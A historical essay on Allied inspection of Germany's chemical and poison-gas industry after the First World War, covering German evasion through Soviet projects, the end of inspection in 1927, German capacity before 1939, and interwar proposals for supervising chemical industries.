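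The Allies accepted Germany's disclosure under Article 172, at least officially. On 29 September 1922 they sent Germany a list of five remaining failures, which did not include that article. This was a weak endorsement, because Foch's committee had reported only that Germany had disclosed the information, not that it was complete or true. Allied chemists could compare the German account of mustard gas or diphosgene with what Hartley's party had learned at the works. They could have learned most from the disclosure about substances that German laboratories had prepared but the army had never fired, but for those they had nothing comparable to check it against.

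They also lacked good figures for quantities. The same list of September 1922 included the complaint that Germany had still not delivered statistics on the war material it possessed at the Armistice. Without them, an inspector who knew how a firm had made a gas could not work out how much of the wartime stock he should have found. Burns and Urquidi report that, judging by later research in captured German documents, the inspectors discovered all the significant violations of these first years, though they caution that people who break treaties may not record it.

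Another of the five complaints was that certain factories had not converted to peacetime production. This was not a problem at the dye works, which had been making dyes under the observation of Allied officers since 1919.

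## Evasion and the end of inspection, 1922–1927

When the Allies sent Germany their list of five remaining failures in September 1922, they also offered to replace the Control Commission with a smaller Committee of Guarantee once Germany had corrected them. A committee of this kind had already taken over for the air clauses. The German government replied that the treaty left any later supervision to the League of Nations. The two sides were still negotiating when French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr in January 1923. Inspection almost stopped until September 1924, and during that time the German army arranged to have poison gas made in the Soviet Union.

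### What each ally wanted from inspection

Britain and France had disagreed about the purpose of inspection from the start. According to Tanner, Lloyd George saw disarmament as a temporary penalty, after which a democratic Germany could join the League as an equal. French leaders expected Germany to seek revenge whoever governed it, and they valued the Commission as a way to contain it. British ministers could therefore regard the end of inspection as a success, even though French officers would lose the right to enter any factory in Germany.

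At San Remo in April 1920, Allied leaders argued over whether Germany was unable or unwilling to comply. Lloyd George thought the German government meant well, but the French premier, Alexandre Millerand, thought it was lying. Burns and Urquidi point out that the answer determined whether Germany deserved more time or sanctions. Two months later Foch's committee drafted a statement accusing Germany of "bad faith", and Lloyd George had the phrase changed to "lack of goodwill". Tanner believes the German government deliberately slowed the work, hoping the Allies would soften their terms.

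The American absence made France less willing to compromise. The US Senate never approved a separate promise to help France against a German attack, and Britain's matching promise lapsed as a result. In 1923 a new rule requiring unanimous votes gave British officers a veto in the Commission, and Tanner says its work then slowed considerably. The Ruhr crisis also interrupted inspections that year, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the rule caused.

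German obstruction had also become rougher. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt in October 1922 and at Passau in November, and Germany paid a fine of £50,000. (Tanner puts these incidents in 1924, but General Bingham had already described them in 1923.) Bingham considered the incidents exceptional and thought the work as a whole had gone smoothly.

### The Ruhr and the seizure of BASF

France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had defaulted on reparations, but the occupation greatly damaged disarmament. The German government adopted passive resistance and refused to take part in inspections by French or Belgian officers. The Commission made three visits in 1923 without officers from either country. Although Britain had opposed the occupation, it then agreed not to continue without its allies, and the visits stopped for the rest of the year.

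BASF's works at Ludwigshafen lay in territory that France had occupied since the Armistice, outside the Ruhr. In the early hours of 15 May 1923, about a regiment of Moroccan troops, two squadrons of cavalry and some tanks surrounded the works, according to a fire chief's report quoted in *“Productive Collateral” or “Economic Sense?”*. By 4.30 a.m. soldiers held every gate. The directors who lived in the town had already left, so the French took three deputy directors hostage.

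The soldiers entered the Ludwigshafen works and occupied the main dye store, but at Oppau they held only the main gates. The French wanted goods they could sell or use, as security for unpaid reparations. If they had wanted to reduce Germany's war potential, they would have started with the ammonia and nitric acid plant at Oppau. Some of the confiscated goods later turned up in dubious circumstances, and BASF received an offer to buy them back. In two agreements that November and December, the German chemical industry undertook to deliver dyes, drugs and nitrogen products as reparations.

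The *Mission Interalliée de Contrôle des Usines et des Mines* (inter-Allied mission for the control of factories and mines) also dealt with German industry in 1923. It negotiated reparations deliveries, mainly of coal, and was separate from the Control Commission despite the similar name. The seizure of May 1923 did nothing to advance the Commission's work.

### Stoltzenberg's gas projects

The German army could not easily have prepared for gas warfare at the big dye works. French officers could enter BASF whenever they liked, and all the large firms had export markets to lose. Perhaps for these reasons, the army turned to Hugo Stoltzenberg, a Hamburg chemical manufacturer who had worked in Germany's wartime gas service.

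Fritz Haber, who had discovered how to make ammonia from its elements, had also supervised the first large gas attack, in April 1915. Thompson (2021) writes in *The Pale Death* that its uncertain outcome led many German officers to question whether anyone could control gas. The army still wanted expert advice after the war, and Haber's biographers say he secretly advised it and recommended Stoltzenberg to both the army and foreign buyers. Haber seems to have provided introductions and advice, while Stoltzenberg signed the contracts and ran the works.

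General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army command, wanted to keep his dealings with the Soviet Union away from ministers. In September 1922 he wrote that even the "official knowledge" of the German government must be excluded. Burns and Urquidi cite a historian who warns against taking this too literally, since leading members of every cabinet knew something of the army's secret work and some supported it. But ministers could more easily deny it to the Allies if they had no official knowledge of it.

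The army worked through a front company, Gefu, which joined Soviet partners in setting up a firm, Bersol, near Samara on the Volga. *Chemische Fabrik Stoltzenberg*, a history of Stoltzenberg's business, treats 1923 as the key year for the project. Vandenbroeck, in *Russia, Germany, and Poland 1917-1945 Part Seven*, a popular account, describes Stoltzenberg completing the contract during the Ruhr crisis, when war seemed close and inflation was destroying German savings. The crisis made the army's preparations more urgent and kept Allied inspectors away. But it cannot have been the only cause of the project, because the army had been negotiating with the Soviets since 1921 or earlier.

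By 1925, according to Vandenbroeck, Bersol was making superphosphate fertiliser and only small quantities of gas. The history of the firm describes a crisis at Samara and then the end of the project, which left Stoltzenberg's business struggling to survive. He had evidently carried much of the financial risk himself. The army then looked for places to test gas in the Soviet Union. Tanner dates gas production and experiments at Saratov, also on the Volga, to before April 1922. That is probably too early, because Burns and Urquidi describe the collaboration up to the end of that year as mainly administrative.

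Stoltzenberg also started a plant for the army at Gräfenhainichen in central Germany, but it seems never to have produced a useful amount of gas. His work for Spain was probably more productive. GN-STAT (2025), a campaign group, dates Spain's chemical war in northern Morocco to 1921–1927. Historians generally credit Stoltzenberg with helping Spain make its gas, but it is unclear how much of it depended on his plant and materials. The gas went to the Spanish army, and Germany gained at most some practical experience.

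Neither the Samara project nor the Spanish one clearly broke Article 171, which prohibited making gas in Germany or importing it. Burns and Urquidi suggest that German firms could legally evade the treaty by producing forbidden weapons abroad, even with military subsidies. The Commission's officers had no right to visit either place.

### The general inspection of 1924–25

Germany gave up passive resistance in late 1923 and allowed inspections on two days in January 1924, hoping these would be the last, but the Allies insisted on a full inspection of the country. In May they gave Germany thirty days to agree, in a note that *Time* called a virtual ultimatum. A change of government in Paris then helped prevent a confrontation. The new premier, Édouard Herriot, joined the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, in promising to withdraw the Commission once Germany had met the five demands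 of 1922.

Germany accepted on 30 June, the last possible day. Time reported that Chancellor Wilhelm Marx asked for a month's delay to let public anger subside and wanted the inspectors to begin with factories. The inspectors started on 8 September, ten weeks after Germany had agreed, which left ample time to move portable equipment or incriminating papers.

The officers made almost 800 visits in the first six weeks and more than 2,000 by the time they finished on 25 January 1925. They met few serious incidents, though the army ministry and the patriotic associations resisted passively. Tanner reports that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases, but Burns and Urquidi say that most of the failures listed in 1922 remained and that the officers found many new ones. Both accounts may be right, because a percentage of cases doesn't show how much each case mattered. The revival of the General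 Staff, which the treaty had abolished, could count the same as a forgotten store of rifles.

In their first statement on factories, on 5 January 1925, the Allies told Germany that numerous factories had still not converted to peacetime production, but did not identify them. The German government reasonably objected that it could not answer charges without details. The Allies did not provide these until 5 June, under thirteen headings that included several dozen specific charges. According to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925), the Commission's own report, published a few days later, accused Germany of obstruction and dissimulation, particularly over military training and hidden arms.

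The table shows which matters the Allies considered unsettled at five dates, based on the lists in Burns and Urquidi. It combines some of the original headings and leaves out a few minor ones.

| Matter | Sept 1922 | Jan 1925 | June 1925 | Nov 1925 | Dec 1926 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | – |
| Unconverted factories | Listed | Listed | Listed | – | – |
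| Surplus war material | Listed | Listed | Listed | – | – |
| Records of stocks or production | Listed | – | Listed | – | – |
| Laws on arms and the arms trade | Listed | Listed | Listed | – | Listed |
| General Staff or army command | – | Listed | Listed | Listed | – |
| Short-term recruits | – | Listed | Listed | – | – |
| Secret military associations | – | – | – | Listed | – |
| Fortifications | – | – | Listed | – | Listed |
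| Gas or chemical works | – | – | – | – | – |

Some of the charges about factories may have concerned chemical works, but the Allies never listed gas under a separate heading. This is consistent with the Commission's rule on convertible plant, under which a dye works counted as converted once it was making dyes again.

The Allies penalized Germany for the failures they found by keeping their troops in the northern Rhineland, around Cologne, for a year after they were due to leave on 10 January 1925. During that time Germany appointed a general to work with the Commission, and in October Krupp began demolishing its great gun-making plants. In November Foch's committee reported "genuine efforts" to disarm, and the Allies agreed to leave even though some points remained unresolved.

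French officials were less satisfied. In January 1926, according to the Press Association's *Germany Must Disarm*, they pointed to the Commission's finding that Germany had done nothing to reform the police or convert its munitions factories. The finding about the factories cannot have been literally true if Krupp was demolishing its gun plants, though Krupp's work would not have shown that other firms were complying.

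### The bargain that ended control

The Locarno agreements of late 1925, in which Germany accepted its western frontier, made the Allies less willing to quarrel over disarmament. General Morgan, a British member of the Commission, later said that it was withdrawn in return for Locarno. Germany joined the League in September 1926, and on 10 November Britain proposed a list of minimum conditions for ending control. France still wanted permanent supervision in the Rhineland, but its foreign minister, Aristide Briand, gave way after Germany and Britain objected.

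In early December German Social Democrats leaked details of the army's dealings with the Soviets to the *Manchester Guardian*. They alleged that the army had produced aircraft, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and brought them to Germany. If Bersol made as little gas as Vandenbroeck suggests, Germany could not have imported much from there. But the main allegation, that the army was working secretly with the Soviets, was true. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, repeated the charges in the Reichstag on 16 December, and Tanner says the Soviets confirmed them.

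By then the Allies had agreed, at Geneva on 11–12 December, to withdraw the Commission. Only German fortifications in the east and the export of war material were still in dispute. The Allies wanted Germany to demolish 88 of the fortifications, Germany offered 20, and the two sides settled on 28. After the withdrawal a few experts stayed at the Allied embassies in Berlin to settle the remaining points, according to Hansard's *Peace Treaties Disarmament*. They had no general right to inspect, and even their visits to the fortifications required a separate agreement with Germany.

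The Commission's authority ended on 31 January 1927, although a few officers stayed to wind up its affairs. The U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* and a British minister's answer in Hansard (1927) both give this date. Tanner gives 1 February, probably because of events in Paris. A Press Association cable of 2 February, *Historic Scene*, described the Commission as having ceased to exist there the day before. But the Commission had its headquarters in Berlin. In Paris on 1 February, the Conference of Ambassadors approved the settlement on fortifications and exports, as The Spectator (1927) reported that week.

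The Conference of Ambassadors sent the Commission's final report to the League on 22 July 1927. The report was still unpublished six years later, though governments had argued throughout that time about whether Germany had disarmed. In November 1933, a month after Germany walked out of the Disarmament Conference, an MP asked the government to release it. Anthony Eden, answering for the Foreign Office, said that this was a matter for the League, which held the report in its archives in Geneva (Hansard (1933)). UN Archives Geneva's *Control of Disarmament of Ex-Central Powers, Germany* (1930), a League file about the report, is now open to the public.

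### Deceived or unwilling to act?

Tanner argues that German secrecy prevented the Commission from finding hard evidence of the army's work with the Soviets. Burns and Urquidi, relying on later research in German documents, conclude that between 1923 and 1927 the Commission missed many details but no important violation. But they also say that the Allies did not know of the Soviet dealings in 1920–1922, and that the dealings became public only in 1926. Their conclusion holds for the gas project only if the project was unimportant or a leak to a newspaper counts as detection by the Commission.

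Bersol was unimportant as a source of gas, but nobody could have known in 1923 that it would fail, so missing the gas works was still a failure of inspection. The Allies had some early warning of German-Soviet collusion. In July 1920, for example, the German government ignored the Commission's requests to stop a train carrying 100 guns and 10,000 smaller weapons to Russia. But there is no good evidence that, before the leak of December 1926, the Commission knew what Stoltzenberg was doing. The army probably did deceive the inspectors about gas, helped considerably by the limits on where they could go.

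The other violations support the opposite reading. The Commission found and reported the revived General Staff, the short-term recruits and the new fortifications. The Allied governments used the occupation of Cologne to obtain some improvements, then accepted promises or compromises on the rest. This may have been sensible, because the Ruhr occupation had shown that sending in troops could stop inspection altogether, and Britain would not have supported another occupation.

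After the leak the Allied governments could no longer claim ignorance about gas either. They had almost two months before the Commission withdrew, and it could have inspected Stoltzenberg's works in Hamburg, though not Samara. Tanner says they took no action. He thinks they had come to worry more about a German-Soviet alliance than about breaches of the treaty, and a dispute over gas might have pushed Germany closer to Moscow.

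On 20 May 1928 a tank of phosgene burst at Stoltzenberg's works in Hamburg. Two days later The Times' *Explosion of phosgene gas at Hamburg* (1928) reported that seven people had died, more than 100 were in hospital, and the effects had been felt up to six miles away. The police and firemen had no gas protection, and masks had to come from Berlin and the army. The newspaper recalled that the Socialists had named the firm in 1926, when they alleged that the army had made secret preparations during the Ruhr crisis while trying to avoid trouble with the Commission.

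The accident revealed that a firm linked to the army's secret programme was keeping several tanks of phosgene, a war gas, in a large city. It did not prove that the programme was still running, because phosgene also had lawful uses in dye making and reporters were still asking where this supply had come from. If it was left over from the war, Germany should arguably have surrendered it in 1920, and the inspectors had missed it. If it was new, its legality depended on what Stoltzenberg meant to do with it.

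The Foreign Office filed the newspaper report. Article 213 still allowed the League Council to order an investigation by majority vote, but no government ever asked it to inspect anything in Germany.

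## German chemical war capacity after the inspectors left

When the Control Commission left in 1927, the German army had about five people of its own working on poison gas. The group began with three people in 1924, studying known gases in order to protect troops against them, and in 1927 the army moved it to the Weapons Office without adding staff. Mills gives these details in *Chemical Warfare Installations in the Munsterlager Area*, a report on Allied interrogations at the army's main gas testing ground in the spring of 1945. The prisoners had some reason to make their early work look small and defensive. They also got at least one date wrong, dating the start of production at the Dyhernfurth nerve gas works to 1939, about three years too early. But SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives a similar picture of the 1920s in its history of chemical weapons.

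### Gas production and stocks

From 1926 a laboratory at the technical university in Berlin-Charlottenburg made the small amounts of gas the army needed to test masks and other equipment. In 1928 about thirty Germans began trials near Volsk, on the Volga, in a joint project with the Soviet army. They studied how mustard gas behaved in the field and built experimental weapons to spread it. The project gave Germany experience but no stockpile, and it ended in 1933.

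The army began to expand its gas work in 1934. In 1935, a pilot plant at Seelze, near Hanover, made fifty tons of tear gas. Large-scale production seems to have started in 1938, when a new factory at Ammendorf, near Halle, began making mustard gas. Production accelerated after February 1939.

| Date | German gas production | Stocks | Army gas staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Laboratory amounts | None known of military size | About 5, with some outside teams |
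| 1933 | Trial amounts | None known of military size | About 30 at the Volga trials before they closed |
| 1938 | Large-scale production begins | Not known | 120 in the Weapons Office's gas section |
| September 1939 | Increasing | About 12,000 tons, four-fifths of it mustard gas | Not known |

Germany's 1939 stock of poison gas equalled about four months of the dye firms' average output during the First World War. SIPRI adds that the army had put only a small part of it into shells and bombs, so Germany could have used much less than 12,000 tons in the first weeks of the Second World War.

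### What the controls removed and what they left

The Allies had the most success with facilities built specifically for chemical weapons. SIPRI concludes that the treaty, as the Control Commission enforced it, destroyed the manufacturing and administrative system behind Germany's wartime gas programme, and that for many years Germany had neither the incentive nor the money to rebuild it. This gives the Commission slightly too much credit for the destruction, because in October 1919, before the treaty came into force, an accidental explosion at Breloh, where the army had filled its gas shells, destroyed about a million of them and 42 buildings.

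Germany still had chemical plants that it could convert to war production, and the British General Staff knew this. In January 1930 its chief, General Milne, reported that German troops were training with gas and that the army had calculated how many gas shells various bombardments would need. According to Burns and Urquidi's summary of his report, he also described Germany's chemical industry as the largest in Europe and able to convert quickly.

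When Germany rearmed, it did little to convert dye works to mustard gas production. Instead, the army paid for new factories, and chemical firms set up special companies to build and run them. This was probably because a government preparing for war over several years had no need to interrupt dye production, which earned foreign currency, and could hide a new factory more easily than a change at Leverkusen. That explanation is likelier than Allied officers having exaggerated how useful a dye works could be. Conversion was valuable mainly in an emergency, and Germany did not face one between 1927 and 1939. The new plants still relied on the civilian industry. Ammendorf stood next to a chemical works that made chlorine, and by the early 1940s Ludwigshafen was making war gas again.

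The third kind of capacity was knowledge. The army forgot a good deal about using gas, because it had few specialists and nowhere in Germany to train them properly, while industrial chemists went on learning. At Elberfeld, a chemist working for IG Farben, the company that BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and three smaller firms had formed in 1925, discovered the nerve gas tabun by chance while looking for insecticides. The army learned of it through a 1935 decree that required laboratories to send in samples of any highly toxic substance they found. An inspector counting vessels could not have prevented this, and Article 172 covered only processes from the First World War.

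### Nitrogen

The Allies had left the ammonia works intact. At their late 1918 rate of production, Oppau and Leuna together could make about 237,000 tons of ammonia a year, containing 195,000 tons of nitrogen. That was nearly nine-tenths of the nitrogen Germany had consumed from all sources in 1913.

That capacity remained in use because it was profitable. According to BASF's *A Troubled Chapter in German Industrial History*, the firm accounted for 45 per cent of sales among the companies that merged into IG Farben, thanks to its fertiliser business. But other countries were building their own ammonia works, so Germany's advantage was shrinking. In a future war, both Germany and its enemies would have plenty of nitrogen for explosives.

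The high-pressure equipment also had a military use that the treaty's drafters had not considered. Carl Bosch wanted the merger partly to finance a process for making motor fuel from coal, which built on BASF's experience with ammonia. The process lost money until the government agreed to support it in December 1933. BASF now acknowledges that the German air force could not have obtained its aviation fuel without IG Farben's process. In 1920 the inspectors had worried about Oppau as a source of nitric acid, but by 1939 the engineers' skill in working with hot hydrogen was at least as important.

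### Seven years without inspectors

Germany did not speed up its secret work after the Control Commission's officers left, which suggests that the Commission had not been the main obstacle to rearmament. Mills records no change in the army's gas work between 1929 and 1931. Burns and Urquidi cite Berenice Carroll's study of the German army's mobilisation plans, which found no significant increase in the general level of rearmament after 1927. They also cite the historian F. L. Carsten, who found that by 1931 the army had made even less progress with gas than with tanks, of which it had ten. In March 1933 the army command reported that it had enough ammunition for only fourteen days of war with Poland.

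The army's priorities explain much of this. In 1931 the Truppenamt, which did the work of the forbidden General Staff, considered proposing that the plan for 1933–38 include no means of waging gas warfare, even as a precaution. The Weapons Office disagreed. But officers who doubted the value of gas would not have spent scarce money on it, with or without Allied inspections.

Money was also scarce. In 1928 the Soviet war commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, wanted to enlarge the trials near Volsk and offered to pay half the cost, but the German army could not raise the other half. The depression that began in 1929 then made every ministry compete harder for funds. Inflation is a less convincing explanation for these years. It had hurt Stoltzenberg's project in 1923, but Germany had a stable currency by the time the Commission left.

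Foreign competition had mixed effects on Germany's capacity for chemical war. The German chemical firms had lost their dominance of the world market during the war, and they formed IG Farben partly to cut costs and compete better. Closing surplus dye plants would have left fewer vessels to convert to weapons production, though there is no good count of how many the firms scrapped. But the merger put most of the relevant chemists and factories under one management, which would have made mobilisation easier.

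Carroll also identifies political deterrents. The treaty's limits were part of German law, many Germans approved of disarmament, and ministers did not want a scandal to spoil their foreign policy. Industrialists who helped the army also took a personal risk. Most of these deterrents depended on the treaty rather than on the Commission, so the ban probably still restrained Germany after inspections ended.

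The Allies' earlier destruction of the wartime plant still mattered, because it made gas expensive for an army with little money. An army that doubts the value of gas may keep a factory it already owns, but it is unlikely to pay for a new one.

### How much time Germany lost

Germany did not resume large-scale gas production until twenty years after the Armistice. The controls explain at most part of this delay, because for much of that time the army did not want gas badly enough to pay for it. A fairer measure of their effect is how long Germany needed to replace its lost plant once it had decided to.

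The Ammendorf works gives the best indication of how long the Allies delayed German mustard gas production. The army placed its first orders for the works in December 1934. The works began producing intermediates in May 1937 and mustard gas in May 1938, 41 months after the orders. The Allies were responsible for only part of that delay. If Germany had kept its wartime mustard gas plant idle since 1918, it would still have had to replace corroded parts and train new workers, which might have taken six months to a year. On that assumption, the loss of the plant delayed production by about two and a half to three years.

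That figure applies to an unhurried peacetime programme. In the First World War the Allies needed nearly a year to produce mustard gas, with less experience than the Germans had. If war had broken out in 1930, Germany could probably have matched that, so the delay would have been less than a year. The controls caused almost no delay for convertible dye plant, because Bayer had needed only six weeks to convert a unit to TNT production. All these estimates are rough and leave out the time needed to design weapons. The army was still struggling to finish its mustard gas munitions in 1938.

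By the Second World War, the German forces were probably at least as well trained and equipped for gas warfare as the Western Allies. In the 1930s, German officers had greatly overestimated how much time they had lost. One commentator whom SIPRI cites suggests that those in charge of gas after 1934 believed they were at least fifteen years behind Germany's likely enemies in development. General Ochsner, who commanded the chemical troops, recalled that in 1937–38 catching up seemed impossible within any reasonable time.

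This mistaken belief may still have been one of the most lasting effects of the controls. SIPRI thinks such fears must have been partly responsible for Hitler's promise in 1939 to observe the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 agreement against using gas, if his enemies did. Ochsner, a general speaking after the war, had reason to present himself as reluctant to use gas, but the teaching at the army's gas school in Celle supports his account, since it included almost nothing about using gas in attack.

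### If nobody had inspected

Without inspection, Germany would still have lost some of its war capacity. The explosion at Breloh would have happened anyway, and Hoechst would have shut its costly acid plant for lack of customers. But the army would surely have tried to keep more gas shells, and the government might have paid firms to preserve some of their explosives facilities.

Inspection would have mattered most in the Ruhr crisis of 1923. If the German army had had a working gas factory and a good stock of shells at home, it would have had little reason to rely on Stoltzenberg's distant works on the Volga. The Volga project is therefore fairly strong evidence that Germany had lost most of its usable gas capacity by then, even though the dye firms could have rebuilt it.

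### If inspection had continued after 1927

Germany did little work on poison gas at home in the first seven years after the inspectors left, so they would have found little had they stayed. They would have had no right to visit the trials on the Volga, where participants risked the death penalty for talking to outsiders.

Had the inspectors stayed, they would also have had little time to find the new factories. The army ordered the Ammendorf works in December 1934, and Hitler repudiated the treaty's military clauses in March 1935. Unless he had tolerated foreign officers after that, the inspectors would have had three months to detect a factory for which the army did not acquire land until June. They could have noticed that the army was recruiting gas specialists, and perhaps found the tear gas plant at Seelze.

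Burns and Urquidi argue that ordinary intelligence was as reliable as the Commission. French and British officers had good estimates of the German army's size in 1933, and newspapers and trade catalogues supplied more evidence. The argument is more persuasive for soldiers and aircraft than for gas. Milne knew that German troops were training with gas, but in the summary of his report he does not mention the Soviet trials, which were then in their second year.

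Better evidence might not have changed Allied policy. In August 1933 the French government sent London a dossier on German rearmament and asked for comments. Seven weeks later the British had not acknowledged it. The Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, eventually explained that he saw no use in accusing Germany while the Disarmament Conference was still negotiating. Continued inspection could have forced Hitler to expel the inspectors publicly, perhaps a year before he announced conscription, but the British government might well have ignored the expulsion as it had ignored the dossier.

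### If the Allies had closed the ammonia works

Closing Oppau and Leuna would have been the most drastic way to limit Germany's explosives production, but it would have sacrificed a great deal of food for surprisingly little benefit. The works could supply 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year. On the cautious assumption that each ton used as fertiliser added ten tons of grain to the harvest, their full capacity would have added nearly two million tons, enough to feed almost ten million people at 200 kilograms a head.

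To replace the lost nitrogen with Chilean saltpetre, Germany would have needed about 70 per cent more saltpetre than it used in 1913, and would have had to buy it with the foreign currency that the Allies wanted for reparations. The Allies would also have lost the nitrogen products promised as reparations in late 1923, and BASF would have lost much of its income.

The military gain would have been limited because Germany had other sources of ammonia. Making 12,000 tons of TNT, a month's supply for the wartime army, takes at least 10,000 tons of nitric acid, or about 2,700 tons of ammonia. In September 1916 German coke ovens and cyanamide works were supplying 12,700 tons of ammonia a month. Losses in manufacture and the acid needed for propellants would raise the requirement considerably, perhaps threefold. Even then, a government willing to leave farmers short of fertilizer could have kept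 the guns supplied, at least for a while.

BASF's engineers would also have known how to rebuild. They had built Leuna in eleven months during the war, so closure alone would have delayed Germany by about a year. To make the closure last, the Allies would have had to keep inspectors in Germany indefinitely and be ready to act on what they found. Closure might also have prevented BASF from developing synthetic fuel, which would have been a much greater military gain for the Allies, but nobody deciding in 1919 could have counted on that.

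### Did control fail?

Burns and Urquidi think the Allies achieved their basic aim of disarming Germany. They quote Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British military attaché in Berlin, who mocked the treaty's petty restrictions early in 1932 but still believed its military clauses had denied Germany "the possibility of menacing her neighbors". Most of their evidence concerns men, tanks and guns, but SIPRI similarly concludes that until well after 1934 Germany could not seriously have planned to start a gas war and would have struggled even to protect its own troops.

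Johnson and MacLeod's harsher verdict makes most sense as a judgement on the industry that survived, because their study ends in 1926, when the army had hardly any gas. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what the Allies should have been trying to do. The controls succeeded in keeping Germany from fighting a chemical war in the 1920s, with help from the army's poverty and its doubts about gas, but they failed to prevent a hostile German government from rebuilding. Hitler's government accumulated 12,000 tons of gas less than five years after the first factory orders.

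## Proposals to inspect a whole chemical industry

Less than a year after the Control Commission began work, Victor Lefebure concluded that no inspector could keep a modern dye industry from making war gas, in Germany or anywhere else. Officers, diplomats and chemists studied the problem at Geneva and Washington between 1920 and 1932, and most shared his doubts about inspection. They did not adopt his remedy, which was to spread organic chemical production among several nations. Since 1997, however, international inspectors have visited civilian chemical plants around the world under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

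### Lefebure's case for spreading the industry

The argument that Lefebure made in 1920 has six steps:

1. Inspectors can enforce limits on guns and tanks, because making them takes special factories that a visitor can recognise.
2. A dye works can make war gas in plant it already owns.
3. No practicable inspection would reveal whether a dye works was preparing to do so.
4. Gas matters more as guns become scarcer, so a treaty that limited only guns would favour whichever country dominated the dye trade.
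5. Nobody can abolish the industry, because the world needs its dyes and drugs.
6. Other countries must therefore have dye industries of their own.

Lefebure based the claim about inspection on what he knew of Leverkusen. The works had twenty huge blocks, and one block might be making a hundred compounds at once. When an official mission asked to see the plant for p-amidophenol, a photographic chemical, the guides showed the visitors a building full of assorted equipment and explained that the firm had no special plant for that product. Lefebure also imagined a new gas made in four stages. The first three would probably resemble stages in making some dye or drug, so a firm could store the product of the third stage openly until war came. It could also run the last stage in closed vessels, where nobody would see the gas.

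Lefebure admitted that a large staff could carry out the inspection if it tested the contents of the vessels at each stage and knew the processes as well as the factory's own chemists did. He was therefore claiming that inspection was impractical, not impossible. Germany's later rearmament also weakens his case, because it involved new gas factories, such as Ammendorf, that an inspector could have found. His argument is stronger for a country that made no gas until war broke out and then converted its dye works.

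According to Lefebure's figures, Germany produced 135,000 of the world's 163,000 tons of dye in 1913. Other countries raised their output from 28,000 tons to 86,000 during the war. If the world went on buying 163,000 tons, German firms would need to make only 77,000, leaving plant for another 58,000 idle. Lefebure wanted the Allies to destroy this surplus plant under the treaty, since it had no commercial use and could make poison gas. It was his most practical proposal, though it assumed that demand for dyes would not grow.

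Lefebure worked for the British dye industry, which stood to gain from his remedy. He conceded in his preface that it would benefit Germany's competitors, but replied that this reproach should not count unless it destroyed his case. That is logically fair, because his employment had no bearing on how hard Leverkusen was to inspect. But his employment is a reason to notice that he spent little effort on how a well-staffed inspectorate might work. If one had worked, British firms would have lost one of their best arguments for protection.

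A more serious difficulty with redistribution is that if a dye industry can switch to making poison gas within weeks without anyone seeing it, every new dye industry gives another country that ability. Lefebure seems to have expected several such countries to deter one another. That might discourage a long gas war, and German officers' fear in the late 1930s that they had fallen behind their enemies gives the idea some support. It would not discourage a government that hoped to win in the first weeks with a gas nobody else knew about, which was the danger Lefebure himself stressed. Countries with no chemical industry would be no safer than before.

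### From controlling production to banning use

In July 1920 Britain raised the question of gas warfare at the Council of the League of Nations. The League's military advisers, all officers from countries with seats on the Council, answered in October. According to Zanders, they held that limiting gas production in peacetime would not restrict its use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. They considered gas cruel, but no crueller than some other weapons as long as armies used it only against soldiers.

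These officers had little wish to restrict any weapon, and the former belligerents were continuing their own gas programmes. But the French politician René Viviani agreed in a League committee that November that gas would be harder to control than guns, and added that nobody could prevent its use without preventing its manufacture. The Council condemned gas and asked its advisers to reconsider how to control production.

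Whereas Lefebure wanted to spread factories, Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, suggested in 1921 that scientists publish their research on war gases. He believed that no country could gain from using a gas that all the others understood. Publication would have helped chemists prepare masks and treatments, but a country without a chemical industry could not have made much gas from a published recipe, as the Allies' long wait for mustard gas had shown.

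At the Washington Conference in January 1922, a few members of the subcommittee on gas thought that laws might limit the quantities a country made. The majority disagreed and proposed banning the use of gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on the origins of the ban, recounts how the American delegation then overrode its own experts, who wanted no restriction on the use of gas. On the day the subcommittee reported, Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, proposed a complete ban on use, and the conference adopted it. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, because France objected to its rules on submarines.

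The same difficulty came up in 1925 at a Geneva conference on the arms trade. An American senator, Theodore Burton, wanted the conference to deal with gas, and according to The Trench's *Geneva Protocol at 90*, the delegates unexpectedly found themselves trying to separate weapons from ordinary chemicals. They failed because the same compounds served as both. A trade ban would also have left countries without a chemical industry unable to retaliate against countries that could make their own gas. The delegates therefore dropped trade controls on gas and signed the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits using gas in war but not making or owning it.

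### Three methods of supervision

In 1932 the League's general disarmament conference asked experts from ten countries, not including Germany, whether anyone could supervise a ban on preparing for gas warfare. Their answer, the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932), examines three methods.

The experts judged that international control of what chemical factories made was conceivable in theory but impossible in practice. Trade statistics would not be enough, because they left out stocks, factory capacity and what buyers did with a product. Inspectors could learn more, and the experts thought inspection worked well where governments already supervised the making of alcohol, salt and acetic acid in order to tax them. But tax inspectors had to be in the factory permanently or free to enter at any moment, and they covered only a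 few products. Inspectors looking for war gas would have had to watch almost the entire industry, because chemists can turn so many substances into others. This would have exposed trade secrets, and a firm could still have cheated by stockpiling half-finished products or storing spare parts to hide its true capacity.

Governments could instead regulate production by limiting each country's capacity or stocks, so that none had too great an advantage. The experts thought this unrealistic as well. Chemical industries had grown up near deposits of salt and coal, and some governments had built their own at a loss because they had learned in the war not to depend on foreigners. These governments were already doing half of what Lefebure wanted, but they would not accept a limit on the capacity they had built. Stocks were no easier to limit, because a dye firm might have a full warehouse when fashions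 changed, and a fertiliser firm because of the weather. A limit that allowed for this would also have let a dishonest firm build up large stocks.

The remaining method left production free and banned only the intention to use the products for war, so supervisors had to judge what the production was for. A government might subsidise nitrogen to make fertiliser or explosives, and the factory would look the same in either case. The only fairly reliable sign the experts found was a government ordering, for its own account, a substance with no known peaceful use, such as mustard gas. Unusual output or stocks of ordinary chemicals could suggest bad intent but never prove it.

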